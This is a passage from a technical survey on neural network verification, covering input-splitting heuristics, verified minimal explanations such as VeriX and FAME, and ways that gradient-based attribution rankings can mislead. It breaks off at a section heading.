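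Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared this shadow-price rule with smear values on ACAS Xu, using the same program and allowing three hours per network. Shadow prices reduced the number of boxes from 464 to 164 for property 3 and from 5,241 to 4,541 for property 1, but increased it from 95 to 245 for property 8. The shadow-price rule settled property 6 with 1,210 boxes, while the smear rule ran out of time after 1,808. Shadow prices were faster on eight of the ten properties, though often by only 10% to 20%.

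### Reusing the verifier's own coefficients

Many verifiers bound the output between two linear functions of the inputs, one that lies below it everywhere in the box and one that lies above. *ReCIPH* (2022) introduces a rule of the same name that uses the coefficients of these functions as sensitivity scores. For dimension i, the score is

width of the range of xi × |lower coefficient + upper coefficient| / 2.

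The score takes almost no extra time because the verifier has already computed both coefficients, whereas a smear value needs another backward pass for every box. Durand found that computing gradients took 39 of the 51 seconds in one ACAS Xu run.

Durand compared three rules in PyRAT, a verifier developed at the French research institute CEA. The table gives the number of boxes analysed to prove each property on all the networks listed.

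| ACAS Xu property | Networks | Widest range | Smear value | ReCIPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 68,467 | 16,521 | 15,289 |
| 3 | 42 | 319,306 | 209,924 | 16,140 |
| 4 | 42 | 25,906 | 2,206 | 1,828 |
| 5 | 1 | 142,637 | 29,169 | 7,023 |
| 9 | 1 | 3,055 | 3,877 | 2,395 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,331 | 217 | 335 |

ReCIPH needed the fewest boxes for every property except the last. Where ReCIPH did better, the smear value needed anywhere from slightly more boxes to thirteen times as many. For property 9, the smear value needed more boxes than splitting the widest range did. The table covers only properties that hold.

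The rule also works for other kinds of networks. Durand tested it on a seven-input network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms and uses the smooth sigmoid function instead of ReLU. For one property, ReCIPH produced 23 boxes, compared with 1,613 from cutting the widest range. An attempt to learn a better rule by reinforcement learning was inconclusive.

ReCIPH may overlook useful splits because it adds the two coefficients before taking the absolute value. If the lower function falls as xi increases and the upper one rises equally steeply, xi scores zero, although splitting its range might tighten both bounds.

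### Differentiating the size of the enclosure

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, use gradients differently. Their verifier, part of the CORA toolbox, encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of vectors called generators. Each point in the zonotope is the centre plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by a number from −1 to 1. They measure the zonotope's size by taking the square root of the sum of all the squared generator entries.

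They compare two scores, where ri is half the width of the range of xi:

- local gradient: ri × the length of the gradient of the outputs with respect to xi, at the midpoint of the box;
- enclosure gradient: ri × the rate at which the size of the output zonotope grows with ri.

The local gradient describes how the network behaves near the midpoint, but it does not show whether splitting a range would tighten the bounds. The enclosure gradient measures how much each range contributes to the size of the enclosure, which includes the error from undecided ReLUs.

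Koller and colleagues tested both scores on ACAS Xu and on safeNLP, a set of sentence-classification problems. The averages and maxima cover only problems that both versions solved.

| | ACAS Xu, local | ACAS Xu, enclosure | safeNLP, local | safeNLP, enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 98.4% | 99.5% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| Average number of subproblems | 8,580.5 | 620.3 | 6,334.1 | 1,478.1 |
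| Largest number of subproblems | 430,403 | 36,134 | 177,123 | 138,367 |
| Average time | 1.8 s | 0.8 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| Longest time | 85.2 s | 15.1 s | 19.2 s | 14.9 s |

On ACAS Xu, the enclosure gradient reduced the average number of subproblems by a factor of almost 14, but it reduced the average time by a factor of only about 2. The verifier processes subproblems in large batches on a graphics processor, which probably explains much of the difference.

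At each step, CORA can also split an undecided neuron into its on and off cases, and it ranks neurons alongside dimensions using the same kind of score, so the comparison doesn't test only the choice of input dimension. The experiment also omits smear values and ReCIPH, so it doesn't show which of the newer rules is best.

### The rules on the running example

In the running example, the lowest margin in the box of half-width 0.32 is −0.72. Interval arithmetic gives this exact value because each dimension appears in only one term. The decision therefore fails somewhere in the box, so splitting cannot prove that it holds throughout, but it can still find a counterexample.

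The next table shows which dimension each rule cuts first and how many successive cuts are made before the midpoint of some smaller box has a negative margin. Ties go to the dimension with the lower number. "Trial cuts" is a simple version of smart branching that picks the cut with the best lower bound in either half.

| Rule | First cut | Successive cuts to a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Widest range | x1 | 6 |
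| Local gradient | x1 | never finds one |
| Smear value | x3 | 4 |
| Trial cuts | x2 | 4 |
| ReCIPH, with DeepPoly bounds | x1 | 3 |

The local gradient rule keeps cutting x1 forever. After each cut, the midpoints of both halves still have x2 = x3 = x4 = 0.5, where only x1 has a nonzero gradient, so the rule cuts x1 again. The margin at these midpoints stays above 0.14. The enclosure gradient avoids this problem because the undecided ReLUs give all four dimensions positive scores.

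ReCIPH also cuts x1 first, because x1 scores 0.32, against 0.22 for x2 and 0.105 each for x3 and x4. That cut halves x1's score to 0.16, so ReCIPH cuts x2 next. After two cuts of x2, it reaches the midpoint (0.34, 0.74, 0.5, 0.5), where the margin is −0.06. The smear rule cuts x3 first, but that cut doesn't contribute to the counterexample the rule finds, which also relies on lowering x1 and raising x2.

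A real verifier would settle this example faster, without any cuts, by checking the sign of the margin's change along each dimension. The margin never decreases as x1 increases and never increases as the other dimensions increase, so its lowest value must be at (0.18, 0.82, 0.82, 0.82). Durand also found that input splitting alone is poor at finding counterexamples, and most tools run a separate search for them.

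### Cuts at an angle

All the rules so far cut the range of a single dimension. In the running example, the second ReLU switches on where x3 + x4 = 1.5, a boundary that runs diagonally across the ranges of x3 and x4. Cutting either range alone leaves boxes that straddle this boundary. A cut along the boundary would fix whether the ReLU is on or off on each side.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, present a tool called DCut that makes such cuts. A hyperplane is the set of inputs that satisfy one linear equation, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. DCut works as follows:

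1. It picks an undecided neuron and takes the linear functions that bound the neuron's value from below and above.
2. It divides the inputs into up to three regions: one where the lower function is at least zero, so the neuron is on; one where the upper function is at most zero, so the neuron is off; and one in between.
3. It rotates the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to an axis, and uses a linear program to find the new ranges.
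4. It recomputes the bounds, keeping any tighter ones from earlier steps.

Their example is a network that computes max(x, y) as x + max(0, y − x), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The output never exceeds 1, but the initial upper bound is 1.5. Splitting only the ranges of x and y never proves the limit of 1, because the line y = x passes through even the smallest box around (1, 1), which leaves the ReLU undecided and the bound above 1. A single split along y = x is enough to prove it.

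The example is extreme because the limit to be proved equals the true maximum. In a box of width ε at that corner, the upper bound is 1 + ε/2, so a finite number of ordinary cuts could prove a limit of 1.01. That might still take many steps, because small boxes would have to cover the part of the diagonal near the corner.

On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5% of cases. In one case for property 1, it verified 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal verified 621,592. In one case for property 3, the counts were 64 and 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because it has to solve linear programs. It also uses tighter linear bounds than ReluVal and keeps earlier ones, so the angled cuts may not account for the whole reduction in subproblems.

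### Splitting neurons instead

Input splitting works best with few input dimensions. If every dimension contributes equally to the width of the output range, halving the range of one dimension removes 10% of that width with five dimensions, but only 0.06% with 784. Even a perfect ranking cannot help much when hundreds of dimensions contribute about equally.

Verifying handwritten digits with ReluVal became harder as the allowed pixel changes grew. ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 pictures safe when every pixel could change by up to 1, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255. It proved 721 safe for changes of up to 2, and the share fell quickly towards zero for larger changes.

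For images, verifiers usually split neurons, dividing the problem into one case where a chosen ReLU is on and another where it is off. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer adds error, however many pixels feed into it. Once every ReLU is decided, the network is linear and easy to analyse. With k undecided neurons there can be 2^k cases, but a small change to an image leaves many neurons decided from the start. In ACAS Xu, the wide input ranges can leave many neurons undecided, but there are only five ranges to split.

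How well input splitting works depends on the number of inputs, not the size of the network. Durand describes a competition benchmark called cGAN, whose networks have up to 68 million parameters but generate and then assess images from only five input numbers, so input splitting suits it well. Splitting can also help verify an ordinary image classifier's robustness to rotation, because the angle can serve as the only input.

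Leading verifiers can split both inputs and neurons. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces each team's description of its tool. α,β-CROWN, which came first in 2025, can split inputs or neurons. That year it gained a technique that discards the parts of a box already proved safe, which cut running time by more than half in one application. According to Durand, it has included sb-fast, a rule similar to ReCIPH, since September 2022. PyRAT, which came third, splits inputs on small networks, using rules such as ReCIPH, and neurons on large ones. CORA, which came fourth, splits both at the same time.

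Verifiers can also reuse what they learn about one box in the smaller boxes cut from it. When a verifier splits neurons, it may learn that certain on and off states cannot occur together anywhere in a box. This also holds in every smaller box inside it, so the verifier doesn't need to check that combination again after a cut. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, added this kind of reuse to the verifier Marabou. They tested it on three tasks, including input splitting, and measured speed-ups of up to 1.9 times.

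## Ordering dimensions to separate decisive from irrelevant inputs

A verifier can also show which input dimensions a decision does not depend on. It divides the dimensions into fixed and free ones, and proves that the decision holds however the free ones vary within a set limit. The verifier tries to free dimensions in the order given by a sensitivity ranking. As with input splitting, a bad order cannot invalidate the proof, but it can change which dimensions the verifier frees and how many.

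### Sufficient, minimal and smallest explanations

A set A of dimensions is a sufficient explanation if the margin stays positive whenever the dimensions in A keep their original values and every other dimension changes by at most ε.

The set of all dimensions is always sufficient, because it leaves nothing free to vary. The empty set is sufficient if no change of up to ε alters the decision. Between these extremes, a small explanation is more informative than a large one, but "small" can mean two things:

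- A minimal explanation stops being sufficient if any one of its dimensions becomes free.
- A smallest explanation has the fewest dimensions of all sufficient explanations.

Every smallest explanation is minimal, but a minimal explanation can be larger than the smallest one. Suppose the margin is 1 and three dimensions can lower it by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, with effects that add up. Freeing dimension 1 leaves a margin of 0.1, which is too little to free either of the others, so {2, 3} is a minimal explanation. Freeing dimensions 2 and 3 instead leaves 0.2, which is too little to free dimension 1, and gives the smaller explanation {1}. In the VeriX papers, an "optimal" explanation is a minimal one.

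Finding a smallest explanation is much harder than finding a minimal one. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), finding a smallest one can take exponentially many verifier calls under standard assumptions, and each call is an NP-hard problem. The paper proves that this is true even of networks that add up separate components, each of which depends on only a few inputs.

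If each component depends on a single input, a linear number of calls is enough. The possible falls in the margin then add up, as in the example with three dimensions, so freeing the dimensions in order from the smallest fall to the largest frees as many as possible. This ranking of single dimensions is only a guess when the dimensions interact.

### One pass with a verifier

The usual method, which VeriX follows, takes the dimensions one at a time in a chosen order. It frees a dimension if the verifier proves that the decision stays the same when that dimension and all those already free vary by up to ε. Otherwise it fixes the dimension permanently.

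One pass over the dimensions is enough. If freeing a dimension allows the label to change, freeing it later would too, because the set of free dimensions only grows. With n dimensions, the method makes n verifier calls. If the verifier settles every call, the result is a minimal explanation under any order. Each fixed dimension also comes with a counterexample, an input that changes that dimension along with some free ones and gets a different label.

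If the verifier sometimes fails to reach an answer, the explanation is still sufficient, because the method fixes every dimension it cannot prove safe to free, but it may be larger than necessary. In the VeriX paper, Wu and colleagues replaced a complete verifier with DeepPoly, which only propagates bounds. The average explanation for a handwritten digit grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds.

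Unverified explanations are often not sufficient. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked the sets of inputs chosen by Anchors, a popular method that relies on random sampling. The sets were sufficient for 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Harmless alone, decisive together

The running example has the margin

g(x) = 0.3 + 0.5·(x1 − 0.5) − 2·max(0, x2 − 0.6) − 3·max(0, x3 + x4 − 1.5)

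and the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Let each dimension change by up to 0.32, so that it runs from 0.18 to 0.82. The table gives the lowest margin for several sets of free dimensions.

| Free dimensions | Lowest margin |
|---|---|
| x1 | 0.14 |
| x2 | −0.14 |
| x3 | 0.30 |
| x4 | 0.30 |
| x3 and x4 | −0.12 |
| x1 and x3 | 0.14 |
| x1, x2 and x3 | −0.30 |

Freeing x3 alone has no effect, because x3 + x4 reaches at most 1.32 and the last term is zero unless that sum exceeds 1.5. The same is true of x4. With both free, their sum can reach 1.64, which lowers the margin by 3 × 0.14 = 0.42.

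The verifier traverses the inputs in the order x3, x4, x1, x2, from the smallest fall in the margin to the largest. It frees x3 but cannot also free x4, so it fixes x4. It then frees x1, because the margin stays at 0.14 or more, and fixes x2. The fixed inputs form the explanation, {2, 4}.

The scores of x3 and x4 are tied, so the order x4, x3, x1, x2 is equally good, and it gives the explanation {2, 3}. Both explanations are correct, and no correct explanation is smaller. But someone who sees only {2, 4} might conclude that the classifier depends on x4 but not x3, although it treats the two identically. Dimension 2, however, belongs to every sufficient explanation because it can change the decision on its own.

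Two dimensions can also be harmless alone and decisive together because they reduce the same margin, as x1 and x2 do when each may change by 0.22. Adding their single-dimension scores can detect this, since the two falls, 0.11 and 0.24, add up to more than the margin of 0.3. The same check misses the joint effect of x3 and x4 at a limit of 0.32, because both single falls are zero.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that it is unsafe to check each dimension separately and then free all those that pass. However, the method can fix all the dimensions that can each change the decision alone at once, because none of them could ever be free.

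### VeriX's order and random orders

VeriX tests the least sensitive dimensions first, so that freeing each one reduces the margin only slightly. It scores pixels by deletion for traffic signs and by reversal for digits, because a digit's black background pixels can matter a great deal. An explanation of a handwritten 2 may include dark pixels on the left and in the middle, because whitening them could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3.

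Wu and colleagues compared the sensitivity order with 100 random orders for each of the first ten digits in the test set. The sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation, often by a wide margin. They also report averages for digits with ε at 5% of the pixel range and for traffic signs with ε at 0.5%.

| | Digits: pixels | Digits: time | Signs: pixels | Signs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
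| Sensitivity order | 180.6 | 175 s | 357.0 | 854 s |
| Random order | 294.2 | 157 s | 383.5 | 814 s |

The sensitivity order made the average explanation 39% smaller on digits but only 7% smaller on traffic signs. One likely reason is that the score ignores ε. Setting a bright pixel to zero changes it by far more than 0.5%, and the pixels that matter for large changes may not be the ones that matter for tiny changes.

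### Ranking by a guaranteed bound

VeriX+, described by Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, lets one dimension at a time vary by up to ε, keeps the others fixed, and uses bound propagation to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's score. It then traverses the dimensions starting with the one that has the highest lower bound, because varying that dimension lowers the score the least.

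VeriX+ also uses binary search to reduce the number of verifier calls. It tries to free half of the dimensions at once and, if this fails, divides that half again. With the same order and a complete verifier, this gives the same explanation as testing one dimension at a time. The search needs only two calls if every dimension is irrelevant, but about 1.5 calls per dimension if every dimension is decisive, which is more than testing them one at a time. It therefore works best when the order groups irrelevant dimensions into long runs.

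In the next table, the old order is VeriX's and the new order is VeriX+'s. Sizes are average pixel counts, and times are in seconds. FC means a fully connected network, and CNN means a convolutional network.

| Network | Size, old order | Size, new order | Time, old order, one at a time | Time, old order, binary search | Time, new order, binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 186.7 | 179.5 | 92.3 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
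| MNIST-CNN | 105.7 | 100.8 | 439.2 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| GTSRB-FC | 529.4 | 333.6 | 614.9 | 233.8 | 149.7 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 569.0 | 355.8 | 1,897.6 | 394.0 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR10-FC | 588.9 | 465.8 | 438.0 | 292.2 | 238.8 |
| CIFAR10-CNN | 664.8 | 553.5 | 1,617.0 | 448.2 | 371.1 |

On GTSRB-CNN, a traffic sign network, the new order reduced the average explanation by 37%, from 569.0 to 355.8 pixels. On MNIST-CNN, a digit classifier, the average fell only from 105.7 to 100.8 pixels. Wu and colleagues suspect that the old explanations for digits were already close to the smallest possible.

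Most of the time saved came from changes other than the new order. The binary-search runs also test the likeliest rival classes first, which alone reduced the GTSRB-CNN time from 1,897.6 to 1,312.7 seconds. When VeriX+ then switched to the new order but still tested pixels one at a time, the time rose to 1,430.8 seconds, perhaps because each call is harder with more pixels free. The new order also made one-at-a-time testing slower on CIFAR10-CNN but faster on the other four networks, and it made binary search faster on all six.

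VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an older algorithm for finding minimal sets of conflicting constraints. It too divides the dimensions in half, but if it cannot free the earlier half, it tries the later half before returning to the earlier one, so it can depart from the given order. On GTSRB-CNN with the old order, QuickXplain reduced the average explanation from 569.0 to 506.0 pixels. With the new order, the average was almost unchanged, at 355.3 pixels with QuickXplain and 355.8 without it, and QuickXplain took 330.1 seconds instead of 251.0.

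The size of an explanation also gives some indication of robustness. For correctly classified digits, explanations averaged 177 pixels for an ordinary network and 128 for one trained on adversarial examples. For misclassified digits, they averaged 399 and 311. Such comparisons are fair only if the same rule orders the pixels each time, since a worse order can also make explanations larger.

### Better scores do not always give smaller explanations

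Bounding the margin instead of the predicted class's score should give a better order, because the other classes' scores also affect the decision. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* introduces FaVeX, a tool that does this, and compares its order with those of VeriX and VeriX+. The table shows average explanation sizes for networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. α-CROWN usually gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic.

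| Order | Digits | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 94.0 | 851.6 | 310.6 |
| VeriX+ | 77.5 | 289.6 | 222.7 |
| Margin, interval arithmetic | 82.7 | 287.3 | 221.0 |
| Margin, α-CROWN | 102.4 | 287.0 | 204.2 |

On traffic signs, VeriX's explanations were almost three times as large as those from the three orders based on bounds, which differed from each other by less than 1%. A bad order can therefore make explanations much larger. On digits, the order from α-CROWN was the worst of the four, even though it measures the effect of each single dimension most precisely. Interactions between dimensions may explain this, because none of the four scores measures them.

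Sensitivity orders can even do worse than an arbitrary fixed order. Refaeli and colleagues compared the two on nine tabular data sets, using networks with a component for every input and every pair of inputs. The sensitivity order gave larger explanations on four of them. On Adult, a census data set, its explanations contained 52.8% of the inputs on average, compared with 45.2% for the fixed order. It did better on COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, where the figures were 39.9% and 50.3%.

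They also trained networks whose inputs interact only within small, separate groups, which makes finding a smallest explanation practical. On COMPAS, the smallest explanations contained 19.7% of the inputs on average, compared with 23.7% for the sensitivity order and 31.5% for the fixed order. On HELOC, a credit data set, the figures were 21.1%, 62.3% and 55.2%. Part of the HELOC gap may come from unfinished searches rather than bad orders, since the one-pass methods took at least 50 minutes on average and many runs probably reached a time limit.

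### The circularity objection

Boumazouza and colleagues object that choosing a good order requires knowing which dimensions matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to find out.

An order can be useful without being exact, which makes this objection less serious than it sounds. VeriX+ gets its order from one quick bound computation per dimension, while the explanation needs a proof that covers all joint changes. But the quick computations do not detect joint effects, so the objection holds for dimensions like x3 and x4. An analyst would already need to know that these dimensions interact to rank them by their joint effect.

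FAME avoids choosing an order in advance by freeing dimensions in batches. Bound propagation gives, for each rival class i, a linear function that is never below that rival's lead over the predicted class. Let bi be the value of this function at the original input, and let cij be the most that varying dimension j can add to it. For a set A of dimensions, the batch certificate is

Φ(A) = the largest value, over all rivals i, of bi + (the sum of cij over the dimensions j in A).

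If Φ(A) is at most zero, no other class can score higher than the predicted class, so the verifier can free all the dimensions in A at once. This is safe even if the dimensions interact, because the linear functions hold for every joint change within the range that the bounds cover.

FAME then searches for the largest set that the certificate allows. With two classes, it can sort the dimensions by cij and add those with the smallest values until the sum reaches the limit. With more classes, finding the largest set is NP-hard, so FAME repeatedly adds the dimension that uses the smallest share of the limit remaining for any competing class. FAME therefore still ranks the dimensions, but it uses the bounds that prove the result and recomputes the ranking after each batch. It also still uses a traversal order when it tests the leftover dimensions one by one.

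The bounds can be too loose to free any dimension. In the running example with a limit of 0.32, the rival's lead is −0.3 at the original input. If all four dimensions may vary, both ReLU terms are undecided, and their linear bounds add 0.22 and 0.21 to the lead. The certificate therefore starts at 0.13, which is above zero, so it cannot free even x3.

Boumazouza and colleagues tighten the bounds by assuming that at most m dimensions change at once, in addition to those already free. With m = 1, x3 + x4 cannot exceed 1.5, so the last term stays off and the certificate starts at −0.08. Both x3 and x4 then add zero to the certificate, and FAME can safely free one of them but not both, because the bounds hold only when a single dimension changes. The published pseudocode checks the size of the batch before adding a dimension, not after, so following it literally would free both and give a false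 guarantee. With only x3 free, testing the other dimensions one by one frees x1 and gives {2, 4} again.

The next table compares VeriX+ with FAME and with a combination that uses VeriX+ to make FAME's explanations minimal. Each cell gives the average number of pixels and the time in seconds.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.2; 13.9 | 225.1; 8.8 | 224.4; 13.7 |
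| MNIST-CNN | 159.8; 56.7 | 122.1; 5.6 | 113.5; 33.8 |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.4; 56.2 | 332.7; 5.3 | 332.7; 9.3 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.3; 185.0 | 322.4; 7.4 | 322.4; 138.1 |

FAME gave smaller explanations than VeriX+ on three of the four networks but larger ones on GTSRB-FC, so it does not always beat a good ordering of the inputs. Its clearest advantage is speed, since it was 25 times as fast as VeriX+ on GTSRB-CNN, where the extra 131 seconds of exact checking removed no pixels on average. The explanation sizes for VeriX+ differ from those in the VeriX+ paper, although the networks and limits are nominally the same, so sizes are comparable only within one experiment.

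FAME also works on a network too large for exact methods, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 with 1,024 pixels per image. A single batch freed only 5.5 pixels on average. Repeating the process with recomputed bounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image.

### Making each check cheaper

Another way to save time is to keep the order and make the verifier calls easier. Bassan and colleagues do this by merging neurons that behave similarly, which gives a smaller network whose outputs are ranges instead of single numbers. These ranges always contain the original network's outputs, so an explanation that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original.

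If the method cannot prove on the small network that a dimension is safe to free, it runs a counterexample through the original network. If the label changes there too, the dimension belongs in the explanation. If it doesn't, the merging caused the failure, so the method separates some of the merged neurons and tries again.

When it runs to the end, this method finds the same explanation as the ordinary one-pass search. It took 41% less time on digits, 36% less on CIFAR-10 and 56% less on traffic signs, though each traffic sign picture still took about 2.8 hours on average, down from about 6.5. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, the average traffic sign explanation was 231 pixels, compared with 502 for the ordinary search.

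Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, try interval arithmetic first and call an exact solver only if that fails. The intervals also simplify the solver's constraints. In the best case, this reduced the time per explanation by 89%. Elsaleh and colleagues also apply their method, which reuses learned conflicts, to explanations, where successive verifier calls differ only in which dimensions are fixed.

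For large networks, the verifier may time out on many dimensions, and the usual method then includes them in the explanation along with the decisive ones. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes a digit classifier with 230,000 ReLUs whose explanations averaged 452 pixels. The verifier had not found a counterexample for any of these pixels.

FaVeX can therefore divide the dimensions into three groups: those proved irrelevant, those with a counterexample, and unknowns. It lets the unknowns vary too while it tests further dimensions, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For the same network, this gave 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 unknowns, and took about 74 minutes per picture instead of four hours. The guarantee still requires fixing the unknowns as well as the dimensions with a counterexample, because the verifier has not proved that the unknowns can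 safely vary.

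## How a gradient ranking can mislead

A gradient ranking can be wrong about robustness even when every gradient is correct. The gradient at an input may be zero even though larger changes to that input would affect the prediction. It may also differ greatly between two nearly identical inputs, or depend on details of the network that do not affect its predictions. Most of the experiments behind these findings used image classifiers from 2017 to 2020, but researchers found several of the same problems in 2025 and 2026.

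### Flat slopes

The running example has the margin

g(x) = 0.3 + 0.5·(x1 − 0.5) − 2·max(0, x2 − 0.6) − 3·max(0, x3 + x4 − 1.5)

and the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its gradient there is (0.5, 0, 0, 0), so x2 ties for last place even though raising it past 0.75 changes the decision. The zero is correct, but it describes only infinitesimal changes.

Gradients are often near zero because of saturation, where the output has levelled off because the inputs already provide more evidence than necessary. Suppose one term of a margin is min(1, a + b), and a and b are both 1. Both gradients are zero. Lowering either input to 0 leaves the term at 1, so a finite-change score for single dimensions is also zero, but lowering both inputs to 0 reduces the term to 0. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives each input a score of ½, because its path crosses the region where the term is still rising.

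As a classifier becomes more confident, the gradients of its training loss and softmax probabilities shrink. Srinivas and Fleuret point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that noise left over from training can then outweigh the real signal. The margin's gradient doesn't shrink with confidence, but it still receives no contribution from ReLUs that are off.

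A gradient-based partition puts saturated dimensions in the lowest-ranked part with the irrelevant ones. Finite-change scores computed over the permitted range avoid this for dimensions that affect the output on their own.

Gradients are reliable for small enough changes to the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) states that within some distance of the input, the gradient separates dimensions that noticeably change the output from those that barely do. The paper uses one distance for a whole class of models, which works only if the class limits how sharply a model's gradient can change. Otherwise, for any fixed distance, there is a ReLU network that is flat at the input but becomes steep within that distance.

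### Noisy gradients in deep networks

In a deep ReLU network, the gradient can change almost completely between neighbouring inputs. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) explains this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over the paths through the network whose neurons are all on, so two inputs have similar gradients only if they share many of these paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the neurons in each layer are on for any one input, and a quarter are on for both inputs of a pair. Half of the neurons that are on for the first input are then also on for the second, so each layer halves the share of common paths. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, which is about 0.00000006 for 24 layers.

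"The Shattered Gradients Problem" reports gradients computed at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2, for networks with a single input and 200 neurons per layer. The gradient changed gradually from point to point in a network with one hidden layer, but looked like white noise in one with 24.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay to (3/4)^L. Also using batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's values, and multiplying each layer's contribution by a small factor β slow it much further, to roughly 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1.

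All these formulas describe untrained networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the noise, but some remains. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, randomly raised or lowered every pixel of 512 ImageNet photographs by 8, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In a trained network, the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 2%, so the maps still had something in common. But if those 1,000 pixels were part 1 of a partition, a barely visible change would replace more than 700 of them on average, and a robustness measurement for part 1 would then describe mostly different pixels.

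Averaging over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, makes the map steadier. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that needs less computation. It computes the map after replacing each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), which bends gradually where ReLU has a kink. (This β is unrelated to the scaling factor above.) The paper proves that, for a one-layer network, this is the same as averaging the gradient over infinitely many noisy copies. The softplus method takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 of each for SmoothGrad.

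The ranking then depends on β, as the running example shows.

| β | x1 | x2 | x3 and x4 | Top dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | −0.24 | −0.0001 | x1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.54 | −0.02 | x2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.95 | −1.13 | x3 and x4 |

Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well for their image networks. In the running example, β = 1 lowers the smoothed margin at the original input to −2.4, so the smoothed classifier makes the opposite decision from the original. The smoothed classifier's ranking happens to put the interacting dimensions x3 and x4 on top, but it describes a different classifier from the one under analysis.

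### Different gradients with the same predictions

A classifier's softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores. If we add the same function of the input to every class score, the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of that function. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that we can therefore change the gradients of the raw scores arbitrarily.

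Suppose the running example has two classes with scores g/2 and −g/2, and the gradient of the predicted class's score is (0.25, 0, 0, 0). Adding 5·x3 to both scores leaves every input's label and probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient to (0.25, 0, 5, 0), which moves x3 from joint last place to first. An analyst who ranks inputs by the gradient of the raw class score would then put x3 in the top part, although x3 cannot change the decision on its own.

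*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes such a change to VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The maps come from Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer, and should highlight a football in the picture. After the change, the map computed from raw scores highlighted the upper left corner of the picture instead, while the map computed from probabilities stayed the same.

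This does not affect the margin, because subtracting one class score from another cancels the added function. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a ripple with a tiny height and a steep slope, which can still change the margin's gradient. If we add 0.001·sin(10,000·(x3 − 0.5)) to the running example's margin, no input's margin changes by more than 0.001, but the gradient for x3 at the original input rises from 0 to 10. A finite-change score for x3 would rise only from 0 to 0.001, so x3 would stay well below x1 and x2.

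### Baselines and shifted inputs

Two classifiers can differ only in how their inputs are encoded. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier on pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second version for values from −1 to 0. They changed only the constants added in the first layer, to compensate for the shift. Both versions give the same output and the same gradients for every picture.

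Gradient times input gave the two versions different maps, because the same pixel has a different value in each. Integrated gradients did too when the baseline was zero, which is black in the first encoding and white in the second. The maps agreed when the baseline was the lowest value in the data, which is black in both. Whether SmoothGrad's maps agree depends on the method it averages.

Kindermans and colleagues then shifted each pixel by a different amount, using a checkerboard pattern. Now integrated gradients failed with the black baseline as well, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. They could even choose the result in advance. For gradient times input, a shift of

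mi = (desired score of i) / (gradient for i) − xi

produces any desired score wherever the gradient is not zero. They used such a shift to make a drawing of a cat appear in the map for a digit.

The remedy is to convert the baseline along with the input, here by adding the same checkerboard. But this requires knowing what the baseline represents, not just its numerical value, and it does not help with choosing a baseline.

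A change in preprocessing can therefore move dimensions between parts of a partition while the classifier stays the same. Plain gradients avoid this problem, and so does the largest fall over the permitted range if the range shifts with the input. Deletion scores still have it because they set a dimension to 0 regardless of what 0 represents.

### Defences that hide gradients

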